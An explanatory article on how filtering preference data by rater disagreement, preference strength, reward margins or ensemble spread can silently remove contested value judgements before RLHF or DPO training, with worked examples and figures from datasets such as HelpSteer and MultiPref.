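# How uncertainty-based data filtering biases which values a model learns

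## What is uncertainty-based filtering of preference data?

In uncertainty-based filtering, developers discard preference judgements that look unreliable before training a language model on the rest. Each judgement records which of two answers to a prompt is better. Developers may, for example, discard judgements on which raters disagreed, or pairs of answers to which a scoring model gave almost the same score. Many technical reports describe some version of this step, often in a sentence or two under a heading such as "data quality" or "post-processing".

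People filter preference data because raters misread, get tired or click the wrong button, and because a model learns little from two nearly identical answers. But raters also disagree because they want different things, and a rule that depends only on the amount of disagreement treats these differences in values the same way as mistakes.

### From judgements to a trained model

Preference data consists of preference pairs, each with a prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response a rater (a person or another model) preferred. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on these pairs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in three parts: developers collect preferences, train a reward model on them, and then optimise the language model against the reward model while keeping it close to its starting point.

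A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number, r(x, y). To fit these numbers to the labels, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B as

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The logistic function σ turns a difference in reward into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives about 73%, and 3 gives about 95%. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual training method. The reward model is trained first, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. The policy, which is the language model that produces the responses, is then trained to maximise reward minus a penalty that grows as its output drifts away from that of the starting model.

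Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method behind most of the rules below, does not use a separate reward model. Training raises the likelihood of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen reference copy of the model. A constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's likelihood to the reference's serves as the reward, and the Bradley–Terry loss applies to it unchanged. Under either method, a pair the developer drops contributes nothing to the loss.

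Raters usually indicate how strongly they prefer a response as well as which one they prefer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes two common formats, a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Developers then typically reduce the answer to a binary label, and often use the strength of the preference only to decide whether to keep or discard the pair.

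### A split of 70 to 30

Suppose a user asks whether to move a parent with dementia into a care home against the parent's stated wish. Response A argues for honouring the wish and arranging help at home, while Response B argues for the move because it is safer. Both are accurate and well written. In a large pool of raters, 70% prefer A and 30% prefer B. This is a contested case, meaning that the raters disagree because their values, interests or interpretations differ, not because any of them made a mistake.

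If a developer keeps every judgement, the Bradley–Terry model can represent the split. A reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, predicts exactly 70%.

Now suppose that three raters judge each prompt of this kind and the developer applies the strictest agreement filter, keeping only unanimous pairs. All three prefer A with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%, and all three prefer B with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%. The filter therefore keeps 37% of such pairs, and the label favours A in about 93% of those it keeps. The reward gap that fits the kept pairs is 2.54, three times the original. A reward model trained on them would predict near-consensus for A, although the population is split 70 to 30.

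The same filtering is useful when the dissenting raters are wrong. Suppose the prompt had asked for the capital of Australia, and 30% of raters had carelessly approved the answer "Sydney". The vote counts would have been identical to those in the previous case, but here the filter would have done what its designer hoped.

### What the rules measure

Documented filtering rules use four signals of uncertainty, which do not pick out the same pairs: disagreement among raters, the strength of preference that a single rater states, the margin or entropy that a scoring model assigns, and the spread of scores across an ensemble of reward models.

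Disagreement among raters is the most direct signal of uncertainty and the most expensive, since several people must rate each pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) used the MultiPref dataset, which has four annotations for each comparison, and randomly sampled one per comparison to imitate typical RLHF data collection. With only one judgement per pair, the developer can't measure disagreement and needs a substitute.

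The easiest substitute is how strongly raters say they prefer their choice. There is decent evidence that weak preferences are less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and picked the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. "Slightly better" choices were less consistent than "much better" ones, and the researchers tested their models only on the latter. But how strongly one person feels doesn't show whether other people agree. If the raters in the care-home example all feel strongly, a strength filter keeps all their judgements, in both directions, while an agreement filter removes most of the pairs.

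A scoring model can replace the rater. It may be a reward model, a general language model acting as judge, or the policy itself. For example, one of the comparison methods in *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) uses the policy to drop the 5% or 10% of pairs with the smallest DPO reward margin. A margin filter keeps a pair only if the two scores are far enough apart. For a single Bradley–Terry reward model, an entropy filter is equivalent, because the margin determines the predicted probability, and the entropy of that probability falls as the margin grows, whichever response scores higher. A judge's scores on a scale of 1 to 10 have no such fixed link to probability, so the meaning of a 2-point gap depends on how that judge tends to score.

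With an ensemble, developers train several reward models on the same data and measure how much their margins vary. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) did this with ten models and found that they scored the same responses differently in chat, safety and reasoning prompts. In the *Secrets of RLHF* experiments, Wang and colleagues also trained ten models, and computed the mean and standard deviation of the margin for every pair in a large public dataset. The standard deviation was low for pairs with a middling mean margin and higher at both ends. One pair that they class as ambiguous had a mean of 0.0027 and a standard deviation of only 0.22. Both responses in that pair met a request for a running plan by asking the user nearly identical questions, and all ten models scored them almost equally. A filter on small margins would drop this pair, while a filter on ensemble spread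 would keep it and drop some of the pairs with the largest margins.

### Rules built on human ratings

Meta's training of its Llama 3 models is a clear example of filtering by how strongly raters said they preferred a response. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that annotators conversed with the models, compared two responses at each turn, and marked the better one as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. For both reward modelling and DPO, the developers trained on pairs from the top two levels and discarded the rest as too similar. They also removed a margin term that had been in Llama 2's training loss, so the filter seems to have been the main way a rater's strength of preference still affected training.

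A fixed threshold like this does not remove a fixed share of the data. Meta had collected more than a million comparisons for the previous generation in 14 weekly batches, and *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the share marked "negligibly better or unsure" rose dramatically from batch to batch while strong preferences grew rarer. The models had improved, and annotators found it harder to choose between two good answers. The Llama 3 rule would have dropped a larger share of each successive batch. The Llama 3 report also describes a strict quality filter on coding examples, which at first lowered benchmark scores, primarily because it disproportionately removed challenging prompts. The developers had to revise some of the hardest examples until they passed.

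NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the best-documented examples of filtering by agreement. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three people score each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale. If the scores were more than 2 points apart, two more people scored the response. The team kept the three scores closest together and finally removed samples whose scores still differed by more than 2 points. The team also removed the work of annotators who consistently disagreed with the others. They acknowledged that the threshold was a compromise, since raters can differ because of "inherent subjectivity or individual preferences" as well as misunderstanding of the task.

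The successor dataset asks raters to compare two responses directly. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, give the procedure in enough detail to follow step by step:

1. Three to five people mark each pair on a scale from −3 (response 1 much better) to +3 (response 2 much better). The scale has no zero, but a rater can declare that neither response is valid.
2. The team removes the pair if even one rater makes that declaration.
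3. From the remaining marks it keeps the three that agree most.
4. It excludes the pair if those three still differ by more than 2 points, on the ground that the task was "overly subjective" or that raters missed something important.
5. It averages the three marks and rounds the result. Pairs that come out at 0 stay in the public dataset, but the team does not train reward models on them.

In the care-home example, suppose everyone who favours A marks −2 and everyone who favours B marks +2. With three raters, both camps are represented 63% of the time, and the filter then drops the pair because the marks span 4 points. With five raters, at least three always belong to the same camp and give identical marks, so the pair always passes. It enters the training data with a firm preference for A in 84% of cases and for B in the other 16%, and the three surviving marks never show any dissent. Real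 marks scatter more than this, but the example shows that outlier removal can keep a prompt while discarding the minority's judgement of it, which the word "filtering" tends to hide.

Removing outliers also inflates inter-rater agreement, the usual measure of data quality. HelpSteer3 reports a weighted Cohen's kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, of 0.890, and attributes this partly to removing outliers and high-disagreement samples. In HelpSteer2, post-processing alone raised kappa for helpfulness from 0.706 to 0.791. Kappa measured after filtering describes only the data that was kept, so it is weak evidence that the raters agreed before filtering.

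The rule about zeros withholds relatively more of HelpSteer3's multilingual data from reward models, because averages in that subset peak near 0, while those in the English general, science and code subsets cluster around −2 and +2. Wang and colleagues suspect that the peak near 0 may be partly because the multilingual annotators, who came from a different vendor, hedged more often, and partly because the prompts were easier.

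### Rules built on a model's scores

Most recent rules leave human raters out of the filter. For example, *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) lists every threshold used to filter preference pairs for a family of Japanese models released openly with its training process. The model under training writes four responses to each prompt. A judge model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, scores each response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, which covers usefulness, relevance, correctness, depth, creativity and specificity. The best response becomes the chosen one and the worst becomes the rejected one. The team keeps the pair only if the best response scores above 6 and at least 2 points higher than the worst. For safety prompts, the judge scores from 1 to 5, and the best response must score above 3 and at least 1 point higher than the worst. The team also excludes pairs in which one final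 answer is more than one and a half times as long as the other, so that the model does not simply learn to write at length.

If all four responses to the care-home prompt are competent and score 8, 8, 7 and 7, the gap is 1 and the pipeline produces no pair. If one of them is sloppy and scores 5, the pipeline does produce a pair, but it contrasts a careful answer with a sloppy one. The policy then learns something about answering carefully but little about how much weight to give a parent's wishes. Selecting for large gaps in a single quality score will tend to have this effect on any prompt where good answers can disagree.

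Papers in quite different fields require score gaps of this sort, for different reasons. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) requires a minimum difference between two risk scores because marginal safety differences "provide weak or misleading learning signals". *DharmaOCR* (2026), on models that read text from images, gives a reason based on the mathematics of DPO. When two responses are nearly equal in quality, the updates that push one up and the other down become similar and interfere with each other. This argument would hold even if the labels were perfectly accurate. In an experiment on how an ensemble behaves under ambiguity, *Soft Specialists* (2026) kept only pairs from the public dataset UltraFeedback whose scores differed by more than 1, "to ensure high-quality preference signals".

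*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses a model's predictions differently, to check existing labels. It first trains reward models on a small set of pairs verified by people, then runs them over tens of millions of public pairs. One procedure keeps a pair without further inspection if the best reward model gives the existing label a probability above 0.5, and sends the rest to language-model judges to be labeled again. Another keeps a pair only if its label agrees with a reward model trained on human-verified data and also with either the judges or the best reward model.

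The test checks whether a label matches the response the reward model prefers, regardless of how close the two scores are. If the reward model has learned that 70% of people prefer A, every label for A passes and every label for B comes under review. The pairs at this stage had no human labels to begin with, so the test doesn't directly discard any rater's vote. In the earlier, human-supervised stage, the developers also had a language model tag pairs for "controversiality" and used the tags to keep the annotated data diverse, but the automatic test treats controversial pairs the same as any others.

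Some developers reduce close calls by changing how responses are produced, as well as by filtering. For its vision-language model, *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025) discards ambiguous judgements, including "equal quality". Where two scores are nearly the same, it has GPT-4o write a new chosen response to widen the difference. *Olmo 3* (2025) generates the chosen and rejected responses so that they differ in capability. It has no rule for dropping contested pairs, since the procedure is not designed to produce them.

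Not every margin rule removes close pairs, as LLM-jp-4's does. *P²-DPO* (2026) measures how much more likely the chosen response is than the rejected one under the reference model, and keeps the central 95% of pairs. It drops the pairs that the model already gets right by a wide margin and those it gets badly wrong. The paper argues that these pairs teach the least.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

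A model's prediction about a pair can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real variation in people's answers, so asking a thousand more people about the care home would still give a split near 70 to 30. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of data, and more labels reduce it.

An ensemble can separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The entropy of a yes-or-no prediction, H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), is 0 for a certainty and peaks at about 0.693 for an even chance. The entropy of the ensemble's average prediction equals the average entropy of its members' predictions plus a remainder that measures how much the members disagree. If every member predicts 0.5, the average entropy is 0.693 and the remainder is 0, so all of the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. If half the members predict 0.99 and half predict 0.01, the ensemble's average is still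 0.5, but the members' average entropy is only 0.056. The remainder is about 0.637, so nearly all of the uncertainty is epistemic, and a label would show which half is right.

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses this distinction in a training pipeline meant to reduce the number of labels needed. In each round, the policy writes 20 responses to every prompt, and 20 small reward models, which share most of their network, score them all. Each reward model votes for the response it scores highest. If the votes are spread across many responses, the pipeline sends the prompt to the labeller, because a label there should be most informative. If the votes agree, the ensemble supplies the label. The cut-off between the two groups adapts to each batch of prompts.

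On both routes, the pipeline then applies a second test. It averages the entropy of the individual reward models' predictions for a candidate pair and excludes the pair if the average exceeds 0.6. This corresponds to predicted preferences between about 0.29 and 0.71, which Singhal and colleagues call intrinsically ambiguous. The pipeline therefore seeks labels for prompts with high epistemic uncertainty but discards pairs with high aleatoric uncertainty. The 70 to 30 split in the running example has an entropy of 0.611, so if the reward models had all learned it correctly, AERO would drop the pair, though it would keep one split 72 to 28.

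Filtering out a pair rarely removes the prompt. Twenty responses make 190 possible pairs, and AERO drops a prompt only when its route has no admissible pair left. As with LLM-jp-4, an easier comparison on the same subject is likely to replace a contested one.

The test cannot have measured real variation in people's judgements in these experiments, because the labeller is a deterministic reward model standing in for people and always gives the same pair the same label. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A near-even prediction here means either that the labeller's scores for the two responses are close or that the reward model being trained has not yet learned the difference. The timing of the exclusions points partly to the second cause. The filter stays off for the first eight rounds, removes an unusually large number of examples when it comes on, and settles by about round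 30 at five to ten a round. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the reward models' predictions became sharper and that the policy's responses became easier to tell apart. To the extent that sharper predictions explain the decline, the filter had been discarding examples because of epistemic uncertainty that it treated as aleatoric.

Human labellers would bring a further difficulty, because a predicted preference of 0.5 can describe either people who do not care which response they get or people split evenly into two camps that care a great deal. The Bradley–Terry probability and its entropy are the same in both cases.

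### How much the rules remove

In published figures, the share of data removed ranges from 5% to more than half. The highest figure comes from *TOUMAII* (2026), a dataset for teaching models to call software tools. Its developers generated 9.6 million candidate pairs and filtered them with automatic rules.

| Source | What went | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (HelpSteer2) | Samples whose helpfulness scores still differed by more than 2 points | About 10% of samples |
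| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | Pairs discarded in curation | 14 million of 40 million pairs |
| *TOUMAII* | Mostly pairs with zero reward difference; also long free-text values and duplicates | 53.2% of candidate pairs |
| *P²-DPO* | Pairs with extreme margins or poor fluency | About 5% of pairs, by design |
| Singhal and colleagues (AERO) | Pairs with mean entropy above 0.6 | About 5.5% fewer training pairs than without the filter |

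The percentages are poor guides to how much contested material filtering removes. *TOUMAII*'s figure is too high, because most of what its rules removed were rejected responses that scored the same as the reference answer on every measure, and two equivalent tool calls involve no conflict of values. AERO's figure is too low, because it counts the shortfall in training pairs but leaves out every ambiguous comparison that the pipeline passed over in favour of a clearer one. In HelpSteer2, the 10% covers only the final step. Across all stages of quality control, the vendor and the research team excluded about half of all individual annotations.

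For other datasets, the reports give the filtering rule and the number of samples kept, but not the number dropped. LLM-jp-4's rule left 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger. HelpSteer3 has 40,476 samples after exclusions. The Llama 3 report breaks its preference data down by subject but doesn't give the number of pairs that annotators marked as only slightly or marginally better. Lambert calls the collection of human preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and notes that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

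## Are the dropped cases errors, tastes or contested values?

Whether a filter has removed mistakes or opinions depends on what the raters disagreed about. Most preference datasets can't show this, because they have one rater per pair or publish only a merged label. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the separate judgements behind two public datasets, with help from the datasets' creators, and read through the disagreements to find their causes.

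### What raters disagree about

MultiPref contains about 10,000 preference pairs, each judged by four raters. The raters could choose either response or call a tie, and they marked each preference as significant or slight. HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs, with three to five raters who scored each response separately. Zhang and colleagues counted a one-point gap between a rater's two scores as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. They also restored the high-disagreement samples that NVIDIA had excluded.

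"Diverging Preferences" calls a pair diverging if its raters disagreed about which response was better, unless they all marked only ties or slight preferences. About 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs fit this definition. A rule requiring unanimity would therefore drop more than a third of MultiPref.

Zhang and colleagues drew up a list of ten causes of divergence from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset, and their codes matched moderately well (kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2). The percentages below add up to more than 100 because a pair can have several causes.

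| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Two valid readings of a vague prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| How much expertise the response assumes | 10% | 10% |
| Errors or invented facts in a response | 14% | 24% |
| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
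| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal on grounds of the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |

Length is the most common source of disagreement in both datasets. One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and raters had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences about things like length, complexity or how to read a vague prompt influence more than 75% of the disagreements, and that treating these disagreements as noise is a mistake.

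Disputes over values are much rarer. Safety was a cause in 16% of the diverging MultiPref pairs, or about 6% of the whole dataset, and in none of the 50 sampled HelpSteer2 pairs. The prompts probably explain much of this difference, since MultiPref takes some of them from Anthropic's harmlessness data. The samples are also small, and finding none in 50 pairs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

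The table may undercount value disputes, because the list has no category for a moral disagreement like the one over the care home. A coder would have to file it under vague prompts or taste. The share of noise is also probably higher than in the table. The coders worked backwards from the responses, and almost any two responses differ in length, so a rater's wrong click could easily look like a dispute about verbosity. Separate evidence also indicates that many inconsistent ratings reflect no real preference.

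An agreement filter applied to data like MultiPref would mostly remove disputes of taste, along with a smaller number about safety and refusals. I think each of those safety and refusal disputes matters more than one about taste, because a user who dislikes long answers can ask for a short one but has much less control over when a model refuses.

The votes also tend to fall on opposite sides. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, reanalysed the same two sets of judgements. In HelpSteer2, 24% of responses received both low and high scores for helpfulness. In MultiPref, raters took opposite sides on overall preference in 46% of pairs. This is higher than Zhang and colleagues' 39%, presumably because it includes slight preferences. But on harmlessness, raters agreed completely in 87% of cases. Many of these were probably pairs in which neither response could have harmed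 anyone.

### Contested, minority-held, difficult and mislabelled

A pair that fails a filter may be contested, difficult or mislabelled, and one of the judgements on it may reflect a minority view. These four cases are easy to confuse because they can all produce the same split vote.

One contested case in MultiPref is a prompt asking for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response rejects the idea and the other offers some ways. More time or expertise would not make the raters agree. Disputes about length are also contested, since nobody is mistaken, though less is at stake. *JudgeProfile* (2026) gives some evidence that such splits can arise when raters mostly see the same things but weigh them differently. On 21 pairs that divided seven human raters, the raters agreed 92.8% of the time about particular attributes of the responses, but only 57.6% of the time about which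 response was better overall.

A minority-held judgement can concern a pair that looks uncontroversial. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence. The usual date is 1957, when Malaya became independent, but 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia, is also a reasonable answer. Suppose one rater in ten prefers a response that gives 1963. Three randomly chosen raters will then unanimously choose 1957 about 73% of the time, and the pair will pass even the strictest agreement filter with no sign of disagreement. In those cases, the minority view disappears before filtering because too few people rated the pair.

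In a difficult case there is a better answer, but finding it takes knowledge or effort that many raters lack. One HelpSteer2 prompt asks for an efficient way to find a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n. One response proposes the Pollard rho algorithm, and the other proposes a method based on the sieve of Eratosthenes. Most people can't tell which is more wrong. An expert could, but a larger panel of non-experts might not.

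A pair is mislabelled if the rater would withdraw the label on a second look. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) includes a pair in which someone asks what to mix into beef patties. One response suggests a teriyaki marinade or Cajun spices. The other says the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is its use as a weapon, and a rater chose this response as more helpful. The rater may have been joking, but the choice looks like a slip.

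Developers need more than the vote count to tell errors, tastes and contested values apart. They could ask the same rater again, an expert, or people from another background, and each would settle a different kind of case. How people read may also help. De Langis and colleagues had 300 participants judge 1,000 pairs of responses, with three people to a pair, while uncovering blurred text with the mouse. Raters agreed less when they read for longer or moved between the texts more often, and agreed more when they reread a response. Slow reading could be a sign of difficulty, but a conscientious rater facing a moral question might also read slowly.

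Clarifying the instructions is another way to test why annotators disagree. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, classified political texts by rules taken from published studies. One study's rules were vague, and rewriting them raised agreement among the three human coders from about 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of the original disagreement had been about what the question meant. Instructions can't resolve a conflict of values this way, but they can hide one by telling everyone which side to take.

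### Two studies of value disputes

Two papers from June 2026 look directly for value disputes that majority voting hides. Both are partly useful, though their titles overstate what their data can support.

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 online posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. In the test set, 950 posts divided the raters. In 405 of these (42.6%), nobody chose "normal", so the raters disagreed only about where offensiveness becomes hate. Raters also highlighted the words that justified their labels. The highlights of raters who chose different labels overlapped about as much as those of raters who chose the same label (0.586 against 0.568, where 1 means identical). This counts against careless reading as the cause of the split, because it should have led raters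 who disagreed to highlight different words. Some pairs of raters highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels.

That is decent evidence that the raters had different thresholds, but it doesn't show where the thresholds came from. HateXplain has no demographic information about its raters, so nobody can tell whether the outvoted ones belonged to a minority group or shared any values. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that, with three raters, a two-to-one split can also come from one person misreading the post. The evidence concerns one boundary in one dataset, and they did not test reward models.

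*Hidden Consensus* is a smaller study, with 20 Malaysian participants. Chua and colleagues used a language model to help write prompts on local topics drawn from Malaysian forums and social media. Each of the 107 final prompts had three responses, and three participants marked each response as acceptable or not. On 85 prompts, or 79%, at least two responses had majority support. For those prompts, a training method that keeps only the most accepted response would discard at least one other response that most raters accepted.

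The 79% is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If each judgement were an independent draw with that probability, a response would win a majority about 72% of the time, and about 80% of prompts would have two or more majority-accepted responses. So the 79% shows little more than that participants accepted most of what they read. Two responses can also both be acceptable while everyone prefers the same one, in which case nothing is contested. Chua and colleagues assigned participants to prompts at random, without balancing their backgrounds, and trained no reward model.

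The Merdeka Center's 2024 survey of young Malaysians is better evidence of contested values. It found that 49% supported continued privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups) and 48% preferred equal treatment regardless of race and religion. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of East Malaysians preferred equal treatment. A developer who recruited raters mainly from one of these groups would see a fairly clear majority on a question that splits young Malaysians almost evenly.

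### Does a reward model notice the split?

Many filters use a model's scores in place of several people's votes. These filters can remove contested pairs only if the model is less certain about them. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Bradley–Terry reward models built on Llama 3 8B. They trained one version on majority labels and another on each rater's judgement separately. For each held-out pair, they recorded the probability that the model gave to whichever response it preferred, so 0.5 would mean no preference.

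| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all judgements | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rater rejected the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most raters called a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

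On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was about as confident on diverging pairs (0.798) as on agreed ones (0.786). There were only 178 diverging and 127 agreed pairs, so the small difference means little. But there is no sign of the lower confidence that would lead an uncertainty filter to drop the diverging pairs. On HelpSteer2, the model was slightly less confident on diverging pairs, by 0.029.

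Majority voting explains part of this. With one rater per pair, a well-fitted reward model can learn the 70 to 30 split in cases like the care-home one. If each label is instead the majority vote of three raters, A wins 78% of the time, and with five raters 84%. The labels don't record how close the votes were, so the reward model becomes more confident as the developer pays for more raters per pair, even though people's opinions haven't changed.

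A margin filter may then keep these pairs. AERO's entropy cut-off, at a predicted preference of about 0.71, would drop a pair like this if the model had learned from single raters and keep it if the model had learned from majorities of three. The average predictions for MultiPref fall on the same sides of the cut-off. With majority labels, the filter would keep the diverging pairs, at 0.798, and drop the ties, at 0.663. Individual predictions vary around these averages, so a real filter would drop some of each. But it would tend to drop pairs that people find equally good and keep pairs that people disagree about, with labels that record only the majority's preference.

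Training on all judgements lowered the model's confidence but did not help it distinguish agreed pairs from diverging ones. Its average confidence on MultiPref was 0.669 for agreed pairs and 0.663 for diverging ones. The reward model must predict from the text alone how people will vote on a new pair, and whatever leads people to prefer longer or friendlier responses may affect both kinds of pair.

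Zhang and colleagues also tested directly whether small margins identify the pairs that divide people, and found that they did worse than guessing. They used the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen diverging pair has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen agreed one, so guessing scores 0.5. The reward model trained on majority labels scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2. Two larger public reward models, from Skywork and NVIDIA, scored 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref.

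### A reward model that predicts disagreement

A different kind of reward model does better. Instead of a single score, Zhang and colleagues' model predicts a normal distribution for each response, with a mean μ for its quality and a standard deviation σ for how much people differ about it. The difference between two rewards then follows

r_A − r_B ~ N(μ_A − μ_B, σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B).

The correlation ρ accounts for people judging similar responses similarly, and its value in training depends on the share of raters who called a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. The area under the curve in each range gives the predicted share of raters for each answer, and training brings these shares closer to the real ones. The metric for finding divisive pairs is |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B),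 with λ tuned on separate data. A low value means opinions vary a lot compared with the average difference in quality.

This model's AUROC was 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2. A variant that predicts the full distribution of five-point scores reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. Representing disagreement did not make the normal-distribution model less accurate at predicting individual preferences on MultiPref (0.664, against 0.663 for the ordinary reward model). An AUROC of about 0.6 is still weak, and a filter built on such a model would make many mistakes.

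Zhang and colleagues suggest using such a model to find divisive pairs and remove them. They reason that a policy trained on a one-sided label learns to serve a single viewpoint, so dropping the pair may do less harm than keeping it. This is a serious argument for filtering, at least where the alternative is a majority label. But filtering doesn't help the policy learn what to do when people disagree.

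The diffusion-based reward model that Wang and colleagues trained also responds to disagreement. It produces a sample of possible scores for each response. These sampled scores formed separate clusters for 63.2% of responses that people had given both low and high helpfulness scores, and for 37.6% of those on which human scores differed by at most one point. More than a third of the responses with little disagreement would therefore still look divisive.

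### Ensembles

The spread of an ensemble's scores may be unrelated to how much people differ. The ten reward models in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* gave very different scores even to a correct answer about who created Superman. The paper attributes such variation mainly to limited data and the randomness of training. Some of it may be an artefact because, as *RewardUQ* (2026) points out, adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores leaves its training loss unchanged. Two models can therefore give different scores and still agree on every comparison. Measuring the spread of margins, as *Secrets of RLHF* did, avoids this problem.

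*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues more generally that if the training data settles the prediction, all members of the ensemble converge on the same averaged answer and the spread disappears. If the data leaves the prediction open, the spread reflects the members' random starting points, and its size depends on a training setting. Ten reward models that had all learned a 70 to 30 split perfectly would therefore show no spread.

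In practice, a model's uncertainty may still track human disagreement, and two studies of image recognition tested this. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) compared eight image classifiers with human votes on everyday objects and facial expressions. The rank correlation between a single model's uncertainty and human disagreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.55, and disagreement among the eight models tracked human disagreement only modestly better. On 50.4% of the object images and 33.5% of the faces, all eight models agreed while the human raters were divided. The figure for objects exaggerates the problem, because each image had 51 raters and one careless vote was enough to count them as divided.

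For facial expressions, *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a better result with an ensemble. The correlation with human disagreement was 0.657 for aleatoric uncertainty and 0.586 for epistemic. So a classifier trained on single labels can detect ambiguity, presumably because similar faces carry different labels. I would be cautious about applying this to preferences, because an ambiguous expression is visible in the picture, while the text of two good answers about a care home may not show that people disagree about them.

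### Language models as judges

Language models used as judges could in principle do better, since their training data includes a great deal of text about what people argue over. The results are mixed and depend on how the models are prompted.

With a standard prompt for comparing responses, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 73.8% of diverging MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner slightly less often in diverging pairs (57.3%) than in agreed ones (64.6%). Stated confidence also seems to be a poor signal. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) asked a GPT-5.6 model to predict how 100 people had labelled the logical relation between two sentences. Its average confidence was above 90 out of 100, but its predictions missed the real distributions by three times as much as sampling noise would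 explain.

Models predict human disagreement better on highly contested items when asked about it directly. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on hate speech, emotions and HelpSteer2. It compared asking a model what proportion of people would choose a label with asking for the most likely label ten times and counting the answers. On items with high disagreement, the stated proportion was closer to the human one in 98% of comparisons. On the same items, models trained to reason on problems with a single correct answer did worse than ordinary chat models in 82% of comparisons. In content moderation, *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) reports that splitting a decision into several questions and measuring how much the answers vary captures human disagreement that confidence in a single answer misses.

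The best evidence in favour of using models comes from Nakamura and colleagues, who had 13 language models classify 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. Disagreement among the models was about three times as high on texts that divided the human coders. On their measure, it rose from 0.075 to 0.250 in the studies where people agreed more, and from 0.085 to 0.239 in the others. Developers could therefore use model disagreement to choose pairs for human review. But 0.25 corresponds to a split of roughly 11 models to 2, so even on the texts that divided people, a majority vote among the models would usually have had a wide margin.

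These models also came from several developers and applied written rules, which is quite different from judging which response is better. Model judges agree with people less on more subjective questions. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares five judges with three human raters on questions about culture. On answer quality, agreement between the judges and the raters was 88% as high as agreement among the raters themselves. On two subjective criteria, it was only 58% and 66% as high.

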